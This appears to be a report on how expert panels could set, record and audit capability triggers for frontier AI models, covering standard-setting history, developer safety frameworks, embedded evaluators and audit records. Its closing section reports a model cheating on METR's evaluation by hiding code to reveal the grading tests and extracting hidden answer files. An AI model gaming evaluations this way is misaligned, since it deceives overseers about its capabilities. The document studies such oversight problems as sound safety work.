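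Group A's estimates also fell slightly between the second task and the third. One expert went from 45% to 40%, explaining that the third task was more tedious but needed less creativity. However, the question was about a model that could solve both tasks, which shouldn't be less useful than one that could solve only the easier task. The expert may have been rating the task instead of the model, or may not have accepted that the third task was harder.

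For the larger study, the organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, over two rounds with an online discussion in between. The full scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two limits.

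Murray and colleagues found that some experts whose best guesses were far from everyone else's gave wider ranges, but others hardly did, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.8. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task on one question. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

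The organisers gave the same questions to a language model playing five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the human and model estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) takes the idea of simulated panels further. Such panels cost little to run, but using a model to decide when models are dangerous is circular, as Jackson and colleagues observe. For a trigger, simulated panelists could help test the instructions and rating forms, but their ratings shouldn't count.

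Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Jackson and colleagues, whose co-authors include Murray, add that many current risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their estimates may be lower bounds on the risk. That is a reason to use such estimates to check the panel's cut score, not to replace it.

### Who should sit on the panel

Writing the standard and rating the tasks call for different people. For the hospital case, the seats might be:

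| | Standards committee | Rating panel |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, such as people paid to test companies' defences | 2 | 6 |
| Defenders, including hospital security staff | 2 | 4 |
| Academic security researchers | 1 | 4 |
| Evaluation specialists | 1 | 2 |
| Government officials | 2 | 0 |
| Patients and other public-interest members | 3 | 0 |
| Developer staff | 0 | 0 |

Patients help write the standard but don't rate the tasks, for the same reason that residents wouldn't rate questions on water treatment. A government analyst who studies criminal groups could take one of the seats reserved for attackers or defenders, as long as they won't later help set the margin.

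The mix of panelists would be different for another kind of harm. For biological risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls for biosecurity experts who can interpret test results, people who know enough about biological weapons to judge whether a threat is realistic, and biodefence practitioners. A biological panel must reason more about events that haven't happened than a cyber panel does, because it has no record of attacks comparable to the decades of records of breaches and software flaws.

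Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the field and AI, and that such people are rare. If these people accept invitations at the same rate as in SaferAI's larger study, the organisers would have to approach about 76 of them to fill 16 seats. Recruiting is easier for some other questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of which risks deserve priority, included 272 experts.

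Tournament forecasters are easier to find, and they predicted the laboratory trial better than the virologists did, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Nobody yet knows whether forecasters can judge technical cyber tasks. It would be worth having a few rate the tasks separately and reporting their results beside the panel's.

Developer staff know how to get the best performance out of their models, so the panel should be able to question them, but the staff shouldn't submit ratings or stay for the discussion. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US national commission concluded that the industry's own engineering standards reflected the "lowest common denominator". A trigger that every developer was comfortable with might be similarly weak.

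Other conflicts of interest are less obvious. A company that tests models for developers may not want to upset its customers, while a security firm may sell more protection if people are alarmed about AI. Some researchers have campaigned for or against restrictions on AI. As on a licensing panel, the organisers should exclude people with a direct financial interest, such as shares in a developer, and should disclose other conflicts and balance them across the panel. They should also keep their own staff off the panel. SaferAI's pilot lists one of its five authors as a participant, which matters little in a pilot but would look bad in a study that set a real trigger.

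A trigger study needs to be equally open about its funding. AI firms partly funded *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. The paper discloses this and states that funders had no role in the test's content, methods or analysis and did not review the manuscript. The organisers of a trigger study could make the same commitment before accepting any money.

### Access to hazardous tasks

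Panelists can't rate a task properly without knowing what it involves, but some tasks may contain working attacks on software that people still use. Leaks would also damage the test, because a model trained on the leaked solutions would get a misleadingly high score.

The organisers could give every panelist a description of each task and let them try similar public tasks. Panelists who need the full details of a live task could read them in a secure room, with a log of who saw what. The descriptions also need checking; in SaferAI's pilot, the organisers prepared them with the help of a language model, and one of the benchmark's creators reviewed them. If panelists who read the full task give very different ratings from those who read only the description, the description probably leaves out something important.

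Some experts may agree to serve only if their names stay secret, as BioTIER's contributors did. The public record can identify them by code number, as on any other panel.

The researchers who tested novices on computer-based biology tasks knew that their findings might attract the wrong kind of attention, but they published them anyway, arguing that concealment would hide a changing risk from the people who have to prepare for it. For the same reason, the trigger's organisers should publish the standard, the ratings and the cut score, even if most of the tasks stay private.

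### Training and calibration

Panelists first need to understand what they are rating, and the errors in SaferAI's studies suggest good questions for a readiness check. For example:

- Model B can solve everything that Model A can, and one harder task. Can B be less useful to the group than A?
- You are sure that a model would be extremely dangerous. Is it the borderline model?
- The plan allows one attempt at each task. Should your rating assume that the model can keep trying until it succeeds?
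- You want the trigger to be cautious. Should you lower your ratings?

The answer to all of them is no. The real form should also include a few questions with the answer "yes".

Calibration questions test whether panelists' estimates match known results. The organisers could ask panelists to estimate the chance that a particular older model solved each of 20 practice tasks outside the live suite. If a panelist's average estimate is 0.40 and the model solved 13 of the 20, or 0.65, the panelist has underestimated it by an average of 0.25 per task. The same average error across the 40 live tasks would lower that panelist's cut score by 10.

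A panelist can be good at predicting test results and still misjudge how much a model helps people, so panelists should also answer questions about experiments such as the Active Site trial. They could predict the trial's results before seeing them. Anyone who had already read about the trial would need a different question.

Other questions can ask for ranges. If a panelist gives 90% ranges for 20 known quantities, such as how long professional teams took on certain tasks, about 18 of the true values should fall inside the ranges. A well-calibrated panelist would capture 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so someone who captures 12 is almost certainly giving ranges that are too narrow. Seeing their own result can persuade overconfident experts more easily than a lecture would.

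The order of the tasks also matters. Some participants in SaferAI's pilot felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks always got harder. Shuffling the live tasks separately for each panelist would make it easier to judge each task on its merits.

Some elicitation methods give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. For a first trigger study, equal weights seem safer, because twenty questions measure skill only roughly and someone who understands last year's models may misjudge the next ones. The analyst can use a formula fixed in the plan to calculate a weighted cut score and report it alongside the main one.

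## Who could audit an AI capability trigger, and against what record

An outsider could check a panel study of this kind from its plan, its ratings and the policy body's reasons for the margin. To check the triggers developers use now, an auditor would have to start with the companies' published safety frameworks and ask for everything else.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds in words. For example, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A dated changelog gives reasons for most revisions.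 Since October 2024, the policy hasn't specified in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic says its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented ones. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions. In August 2026 the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments.

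Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and define each "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities required. They also set "alert thresholds" slightly below these levels, using test results, expert assessments and other information. The framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review new versions.

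None of the three frameworks reports panel ratings, votes or dissenting views on where to set a threshold. They mostly contain performance standards, so an auditor would have to ask the company for any cut scores.

### What the audit duties reach

A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it had promised when a model reached the trigger, while an audit of the setting examines the reasons for placing the trigger where it is. A developer could pass a compliance audit every year with a trigger so high that no model ever reaches it.

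Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Whether those audits cover how a developer set its capability trigger depends on what the auditors have to test. If they only compare the developer's conduct with its own framework, a developer could raise its trigger the day before releasing a model and still pass. Auditors would need explicit authority to examine the reasons for the trigger's level.

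California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This puts some of the reasoning on record, but the law doesn't require an independent audit of it. AB 1405 provides for a state registry where developers and regulators can find AI auditors, but being listed doesn't give an auditor access to the minutes of the meeting that chose a trigger.

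The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers that sign it agree to describe and justify their risk tiers in a framework, and to explain later changes in a dated log. The European Commission's AI Office receives the framework, so it can question a weak justification. But the code doesn't require a panel or a record of dissent, and the office may have only the developer's account to rely on.

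Anthropic has also promised to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the board approved a new threshold but not assess whether the threshold was too high.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, goes further in its external reviews of risk reports. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists the private evidence METR had used: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences. An audit of how a company set its trigger could work much the same way.

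Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Raising that threshold would therefore also postpone compulsory review, which makes the choice of threshold especially important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review sooner, and METR has already reviewed several reports.

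Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to clarify that a model wouldn't cross it if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while overall progress stayed constant or slowed. According to the changelog, the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. This reason is coherent, but an auditor would also want the company's measurements of research speed from early July, to check whether the revision changed the result for any existing model.

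### The evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to a Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices.

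"Practices" could include how the company sets its thresholds, if METR chooses to look at that. But legally privileged material is off limits, which could be a problem if lawyers advised on a threshold change.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. These are useful questions, but none concerns how OpenAI chose the High and Critical levels.

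Critics have mostly objected to the limits on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when employees who aren't pre-approved contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards exist yet for such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the programme falls short of the September pledge.

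For a trigger, the restriction on interviews may matter more than access to the model, because an employee who thought the trigger was too high may be the only source for an unrecorded objection. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk.

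In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, companies pledged to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI describes its part as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls. Developers apply controls to dangerous models, so this wording covers compliance but not how the company decides that a model is dangerous.

### Who could do the work

Anyone auditing a trigger needs to understand how AI evaluations go wrong, how panels produce cut scores, and how the harm in question happens. Few organisations have all three kinds of expertise, so a small team makes more sense. For the hospital example, the team could include an evaluation specialist, someone who has run standard-setting studies, and a security expert with permission to see the live tasks.

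The team would have less to read than evaluators who investigate a model's behaviour, because the file on how a company set one trigger should be short enough for people to read in full. When outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

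Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. An example it gives of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a registry and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers, so no auditor would lose income by criticising a client.

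### The record

The auditor would need the same file as for any cut score, plus some records that an ordinary test doesn't require.

The file has to identify the exact version of the model. Google DeepMind may treat many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as one model if they share the same foundation. An auditor who has only the model's name can't tell whether the checkpoint that scored 17 is the one the company released.

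The record also has to describe the tools and effort behind each result. OpenAI says the "harness", the software around a model, affects how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. The record should therefore give the harness version, the staff time spent on improving results and the test conditions set in the plan. Anthropic's original policy set figures for some of this effort, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's best performance. In 2024 the company replaced those figures with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. Without a fixed figure, the auditor needs the record of each evaluation to judge how much effort the company made.

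Hazardous tasks, their solutions and the model's attempts belong in a confidential annex. The public file can list each task by number, with its tier, the panel's mean rating and whether the model solved it. Readers can then calculate the cut score and the model's score themselves. The auditor uses the annex to check that the tasks match their descriptions.

The change log should cover everything that affects the meaning of the trigger, including the tasks, the test conditions, the margin and the wording of the standard. Each entry needs the date, the old and new versions, the reason and the evidence for it. It should also name whoever proposed, approved or opposed the change, and list the test results they had seen.

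Finally, the developer has to prove that it fixed the trigger before it knew the model's results. The simplest way is to publish the trigger in advance. If the developer has a good reason to keep it private for a while, it can give an outside custodian a cryptographic hash:

$$h = H(\text{document} + r)$$

Here H is a public function that turns any file into a short string of characters, and r is a long random number added to the end of the document. The custodian records the date h arrived. After the test, the auditor receives the document and r, and recalculates h. If anyone has changed even one digit of the trigger, the two strings won't match. Without r, someone who knew the rest of the document could find the trigger for a 40-task test by trying all 41 possible values.

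A developer could still deposit three documents, with triggers of 18, 20 and 24, and later reveal only the most convenient one. The custodian should therefore number the deposits and tell the auditor how many there were.

The hash can't show what the developer expected. If the developer's last three models solved 13, 15 and 17 tasks, anyone could guess that the next would solve about 19. The auditor should also see all earlier results, including those from abandoned runs, and any internal forecasts. A trigger fixed before training begins is more convincing than one fixed just before the test.

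### A trigger that moved

Here is an invented log for the 40-task cyber suite described earlier:

| Date | Entry | Reason given | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Trigger set at 20: cut score 24, margin 4 | Acting too late judged 10 times as costly as acting too early | Committee with outside majority, 6 to 1 |
| 20 April | Checkpoint B solves 19 tasks | Scheduled test | |
| 24 April | Margin cut to 2, trigger raised to 22 | "Updated threat modelling" | Chief executive, head of safety |
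| 2 May | Two tier 1 tasks removed | Formatting faults | Head of evaluations |
| 9 May | Checkpoint C solves 21 tasks, approved for general release | Below the trigger | Chief executive |

An auditor who checked only compliance would find that 21 is below 22 and approve the release.

The reason for the April change doesn't fit the number that changed. New evidence about attackers would normally affect the cut score, not the margin. With the earlier combined uncertainty of 3.0 tasks, a margin of 2 implies that acting too late is only about three times as costly as acting too early. A better panel study couldn't have justified this margin at the original ratio of 10. Even if the cut score were exactly right, the random variation in a single test would still require a margin of

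$$1.34 \times 2.4 \approx 3.2 \text{ tasks}$$

The removal of two tier 1 tasks in May also matters. The panel had given tier 1 tasks a mean rating of 0.95, so the cut score should have fallen by 1.9, to 22.1. Even with the smaller margin, the trigger should then have been about 20, which checkpoint C had passed.

The auditor could ask:

- Who first suggested the April change, and had they seen the score of 19?
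- When did the new threat modelling become available?
- Would the company have cut the margin if checkpoint B had solved only 12 tasks?
- Has new evidence ever led the company to lower a trigger?
- Why didn't the original committee vote on the change?
- Who objected, and can the auditor speak to them in private?
- Could checkpoint C solve the two tasks that were removed?
- How many times did anyone run the tests between 20 April and 9 May?

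A trigger can be too low, so a company may have good reason to re-examine it after a near miss. Google DeepMind's framework allows for updating an alert threshold that a model has reached if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the alert came too soon, but the records could look very similar if the company moved the threshold to avoid acting on it.

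The difference would be easier to see if a stricter trigger applied immediately and a looser one applied only to models that nobody had yet tested. Under this rule, the developer would sometimes have to delay a harmless model because of a trigger it now considered mistaken. The committee that set the original margin could then grant an exception and publish its reasons.

### What to publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. A detailed cyber task could help an attacker, and Anthropic notes that other safety information is commercially sensitive. Publishing tasks could also let developers train a model to fail them while leaving it just as capable of similar attacks.

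Keeping half the tasks secret would help catch this. Suppose the organisers divide the 40 tasks at random into two halves of equal difficulty, and a model solves 8 of the 20 published tasks and 14 of the 20 secret ones. For a model near the borderline, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 tasks, so a gap of six would rarely arise by chance.

But secrecy also hides weak reasoning. If the company had published only "trigger: 22", nobody could ask about the margin in the invented log. The Reuters story reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. One difficulty is that the same information can be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks.

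Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay with a deadline makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company raised its trigger without a good reason, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

Nearly everything outside the confidential annex can be public, including the votes, the reasons and the change log. If a company insists on removing anything else, the auditor should be free to say whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. An auditor's report on a trigger could include a similar statement. METR's terms with Anthropic already let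 it dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what was removed.

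## What a sound procedure cannot establish

A study can have a balanced panel, clear training, accurate feedback and complete records, and still produce a cut score that passes too many incompetent people or fails too many competent ones. A flawed procedure, however, can leave no reason to use the study's cut score. If half of a panel enters its ratings on the wrong scale and nobody keeps the originals, the cut score might be sensible by luck, but nobody could tell.

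Medical laboratories face the same asymmetry. If someone may have swapped two blood samples, the results can't be trusted. A complete record of who handled a sample shows that the blood came from the right patient, but not that the test detects the disease.

Only serious lapses have this effect. If one of 20 panelists missed the training, the analyst can recalculate the cut score without that person and report the difference. If the facilitator told everyone which cut score the board hoped for, the analyst has no unaffected ratings to use.

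How much weight a sound procedure can bear depends partly on whether a cut score can be wrong at all.

### The case for judging only the process

Early specialists often assumed that there was a true cut score and that the panel's average was an estimate of it. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) describes how a growing number of them gave up this view. Cizek's 1993 definition requires only the proper following of a "prescribed, rational system of rules" and does not mention a true cut score.

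There is a good argument for judging a cut score by the procedure that produced it. Somebody has to decide who gets a licence, and Cizek and colleagues point out that people make such decisions with or without tests. A music teacher has to choose a first clarinet, and a university has to grant or refuse tenure. If there is no true cut score, a candidate who fails can't complain that the board missed it. The candidate can still demand that qualified people make the judgments and that the board announce its rules in advance and apply them to everyone. A candidate who got all this has no grievance merely because another panel might have set a lower cut score. The loser of a close election is in a similar position, since a different turnout might have changed the result.

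The definition also excludes systems that are prescribed but not rational. A board could choose the cut score at random, in public, under rules it had published a year before, but nothing would connect the number to the purpose of the test.

It is hard to judge whether a system is rational without looking at its results. If a method failed 98% of water-treatment operators every year and towns had nobody to run their plants, people would conclude that the method was flawed, even if the panels had followed it faithfully.

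In a note to their 2004 module, Cizek and his co-authors concede that the 1993 definition "fails to address the result of standard setting". The definition covers only the procedural part of due process, which in American law requires an open and systematic process that officials apply uniformly. It omits the substantive part, which requires a fundamentally fair result. Cizek and his co-authors compare this missing part to the consequences of using a test, which the psychologist Samuel Messick had included in his account of validity.

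This concession matters more than its place in a note suggests. A court can strike down a law even if the legislature followed every procedure in passing it, and a cut score should be open to the same kind of challenge. But a court can draw on rights and precedents to decide what is fair, while a testing board often has little more than a pass rate and some complaints.

### Glass and the replies

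Gene Glass doubted that boards should set most cut scores. In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), a monograph that became a much-cited journal article in 1978, he examined six kinds of method and found each either openly arbitrary or built on arbitrary premises.

His most striking evidence came from a study by Andrews and Hecht, in which the same eight judges used two methods to set standards for a 180-question certification examination. In the Ebel method, judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance, then estimate how many in each group a minimally qualified person would get right. This gave a standard of 69%. In the Nedelsky method, judges cross out the answers that such a person would recognise as wrong and assume the person guesses among the rest, which gave a standard of 46%.

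Glass made a rough estimate of what the difference would mean for candidates. He assumed that scores followed a normal curve with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 22.5. The two standards are then

$$\frac{0.69 \times 180 - 90}{22.5} \approx 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.46 \times 180 - 90}{22.5} \approx -0.3$$

standard deviations from the mean, so about 7% of candidates would pass under the Ebel standard and 63% under the Nedelsky one. These figures depend on his guess that the average candidate gets half the questions right. If the average were 65%, with the same spread, the pass rates would be about 37% and 94%. The gap would be just as large.

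Glass also thought "minimal competence" was a confused idea. Toxicologists had dropped the similar notion of a minimal lethal dose nearly fifty years earlier, because there is no dose that kills every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none. Similarly, any minimum typing speed above zero would exclude someone who keeps a job as a secretary.

Glass suggested judging change instead, because people can agree that reading scores have fallen without agreeing on what counts as good reading. In one of his examples, a Florida school district changed its definition of intellectual disability in 1975, replacing a single IQ cut-off with a combination of several. So many pupils moved into ordinary classes that September that the district soon restored the old rule. Glass would have reduced the special classes gradually, from about 10% of pupils to 7% or 8%, and watched what happened. He admitted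 that someone must still set a standard for how large a decline to tolerate.

In the best-known reply, James Popham argued in 1978 that judgment need not be capricious. Rogers and Ricker (2006), in *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores*, name four other specialists who replied similarly, and add that testing depends on professional judgment throughout, including in writing questions and marking essays.

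Popham was right, but he answered only part of Glass's objection. Glass himself wrote that "arbitrariness is no bogeyman". He objected that respectable methods gave wildly different numbers, with serious consequences for the people affected. Showing that a panel worked carefully rules out whim, but doesn't show that another careful panel, or the same one using another method, would have set a similar cut score. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, agreed that careful work doesn't refute Glass.

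Other critics replied that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard found this persuasive only if there is evidence both that someone will make pass/fail decisions with or without the test and that the benefits of having a standard outweigh the harm to the people it misclassifies.

A licensing examination clearly meets the first condition, because the state must decide whether to let someone run a treatment plant. A survey of a country's schools doesn't, since nobody passes or fails it. Shepard thought there were better ways to evaluate schools and programmes than cut scores. Glass's objection is therefore much stronger against NAEP's achievement levels than against the bar examination.

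Cizek calls the debate "as short as it was intense". Boards kept setting cut scores without an agreed theory of what made one right.

### The dispute over NAEP

The 1992 NAEP panels were chosen with unusual care, using quotas and hundreds of nominators, but reviewers argued about the results for the next 25 years.

The National Academy of Education, a separate body from the National Academies, was among the first to evaluate NAEP's achievement levels. Its evaluators compared the levels with other evidence, such as state and international tests, and asked teachers to sort their own fourth- and eighth-grade pupils using the level descriptions. They advised more studies before anyone published results using the levels, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). In 1993 they concluded that the cut scores were very high. The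 same year, NAEP's governing board released the mathematics and reading results without the extra studies, after lowering the mathematics cut scores by one standard error and leaving the reading ones unchanged.

In 1999 the National Research Council called the process for setting achievement levels fundamentally flawed. It found the rating task too difficult and confusing, the ratings inconsistent, the validity evidence lacking and the results unreasonable. *The Status of Achievement Levels*, a statement from the US National Center for Education Statistics, notes that this evaluation relied on earlier studies instead of new ones. Hambleton and colleagues rejected the council's verdict in a 2000 reply and defended the process.

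At that point, the two sides disagreed about both the procedure and the result. The 2017 committee separated procedure from result more clearly. It approved of how the board had chosen its panelists and found that the 1992 procedures were well documented and in line with what researchers knew at the time. It also credited the board with practices that later became standard, such as giving panelists formal written descriptions of each level.

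The committee was less satisfied with the cut scores themselves. They varied considerably among panelists, and the spread didn't always narrow from one round to the next. They also differed between types of question and between easy and hard questions. The board hadn't resolved these problems before it released the results. The committee could see them a quarter of a century later only because the organisers had kept such good records. These records counted in favour of the procedure, but they also gave reasons to doubt the cut scores.

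The committee found no outside evidence in the board's validity reports. The contractor's documents contained no comparison of the levels with any external measure, and the committee couldn't tell whether the board had considered the National Academy of Education's comparisons before adopting the cut scores.

After the panels finished, the board revised the level descriptions, so the official versions were quite different from the ones the panelists had used. The test changed too. By 2017, 27% of the fourth-grade reading questions and 21% of the twelfth-grade mathematics questions did not match any achievement level in alignment studies. But most of the cut scores stayed the same. Even a perfect record of the 1992 meetings would not show that those scores suit the later test and descriptions, because the panelists judged earlier versions of both.

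Whether the cut scores were *too* high depends on their purpose. The levels were meant to reflect the nation's aspirations for its pupils, and an aspiration should exceed what most pupils already achieve. But many people wrongly read "Proficient" as "at grade level", and to them a demanding cut score makes schools look worse than they are. Comparing the levels with another test won't settle whether they are too high. Cizek and colleagues imagine a state where 72% of eighth-graders are Proficient in reading on the state test but only 39% are on NAEP. If the two tests cover similar content, at least one set of cut scores looks wrong, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

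The National Academies ask what a proficient pupil is proficient for. A licence in accounting means that someone is ready to practise as an accountant, but NAEP's levels aren't linked to anything outside the test in this way. The committee suggested tying them to outcomes such as readiness for college, which would give researchers a definite claim to test against outside evidence.

The law behind NAEP's achievement levels covers both process and result. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) states that the board must use "a national consensus approach", which is a rule about procedure. Congress also required the levels to stay on a trial basis until the federal Commissioner of Education Statistics found them reasonable, valid and informative to the public. They were still on a trial basis in 2017.

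The committee nevertheless advised against setting new cut scores at once, because they would interrupt a 24-year record of progress. It preferred to revise the descriptions, and recommended dropping the trial label once the test, descriptions and cut scores matched. It also said the levels had gained a kind of validity through familiarity. Continuity is a sensible reason to leave a cut score alone for a while, but familiarity doesn't show that the score is well placed, because people get used to a badly placed one just as quickly.

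### What the record leaves open

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with the procedure still has to ask whether the test measures the right thing, whether another panel would agree on the cut score, whether people who score above it do better work than people who score below it, and whether the benefits of using it outweigh the drawbacks.

A panel usually has to accept the test as it is. Suppose the water-treatment examination is mostly about chemistry, but most accidents happen because operators overlook a faulty pump. Panelists could rate every question perfectly and still recommend a cut score that does little for safety. Some would probably notice the problem, but an Angoff rating form has no space for saying that a question shouldn't be on the test. The organisers need a separate study of what operators do and where they go wrong.

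A second panel can show whether the cut score is reproducible, and Pitoniak's study of accountants shows why the first panel's confidence is no substitute for that check. But Cizek and colleagues observe that if two methods give similar cut scores, "we could only be sure of precision, not accuracy". No one knows how much agreement to expect, either. Rogers and Ricker quote Moss and Schutz, who argued in 2001 that standards are supposed to get their authority from community consensus, but that researchers know little about how communities reach consensus or what follows if they don't.

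It is harder to find out whether people above the cut score perform differently from those below it. Rogers and Ricker want convincing evidence that people who score above it have the skills in the performance standard. For a licence, comparing people who passed with people who failed is usually impossible, because those who fail aren't allowed to do the job. The state could compare operators who barely passed with those who passed easily. If those who barely passed had three times as many safety violations, the test would be measuring something useful. But violations would probably fall steadily as scores rose, with no sudden drop at 66 or any other score.

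Glass saw that this was a general problem, because if more knowledge always leads to better results, the data alone point to a cut score of 100%. In a 1972 study, James Block tried to find a better answer by teaching matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders, most of them in groups that had to reach 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% on a mastery test. The 95% group learned the most, but the 85% group had the best attitude to algebra. To choose between 85% and 95%, a school would still have to decide, without help from the experiment, how much achievement to give up for a better attitude.

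The costs of a cut score raise the same difficulty. Every line fails some competent people and passes some incompetent ones. If a competent person who fails costs α and an incompetent one who passes costs β, the total cost of the errors is

$$\alpha \times \text{competent people failed} + \beta \times \text{incompetent people passed}$$

Here are some invented figures for 1,000 applicants to run water-treatment plants:

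| Cut score | Competent, failed | Incompetent, passed | Cost if α = 1, β = 1 | Cost if α = 1, β = 5 | Cost if α = 3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 420 | 140 |
| 66 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 270 | 180 |
| 70 | 90 | 25 | 115 | 215 | 295 |

If the two errors are equally bad, 66 is the best of the three cut scores. If passing an incompetent operator is five times as bad as failing a competent one, 70 is best. In a state with a severe shortage of operators, failing a competent person might be three times as bad as passing an incompetent one, and 62 would be best. The panelists' ratings don't measure α and β, so the board has to choose them and defend the choice. Using the table also requires knowing who is competent. Glass complained that statisticians who used such calculations took this for granted, even though it was the question they had started with.

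### A model that cheated

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the score depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated cheating (METR, 2026). METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete half the time. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

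METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
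| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a well-run panel had set an AI capability trigger at 15 hours. The model would be below the trigger under METR's usual rule and far above it under the other two rules. The panel's records could be faultless and still not show whether the developer had to act.

A better plan would have fixed the rule for scoring cheating in advance. That would have prevented anyone from choosing the most convenient figure afterwards, but it wouldn't have shown which figure best represents what the model can do. If cheating counts as failure, the score may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. If it counts as success, a model that found the answer in a hidden file gets credit for hours of programming it never did. For a trigger about cyberattacks, breaking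 into the marking system may be exactly the kind of skill evaluators should worry about. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the same rule could give different scores in another test.

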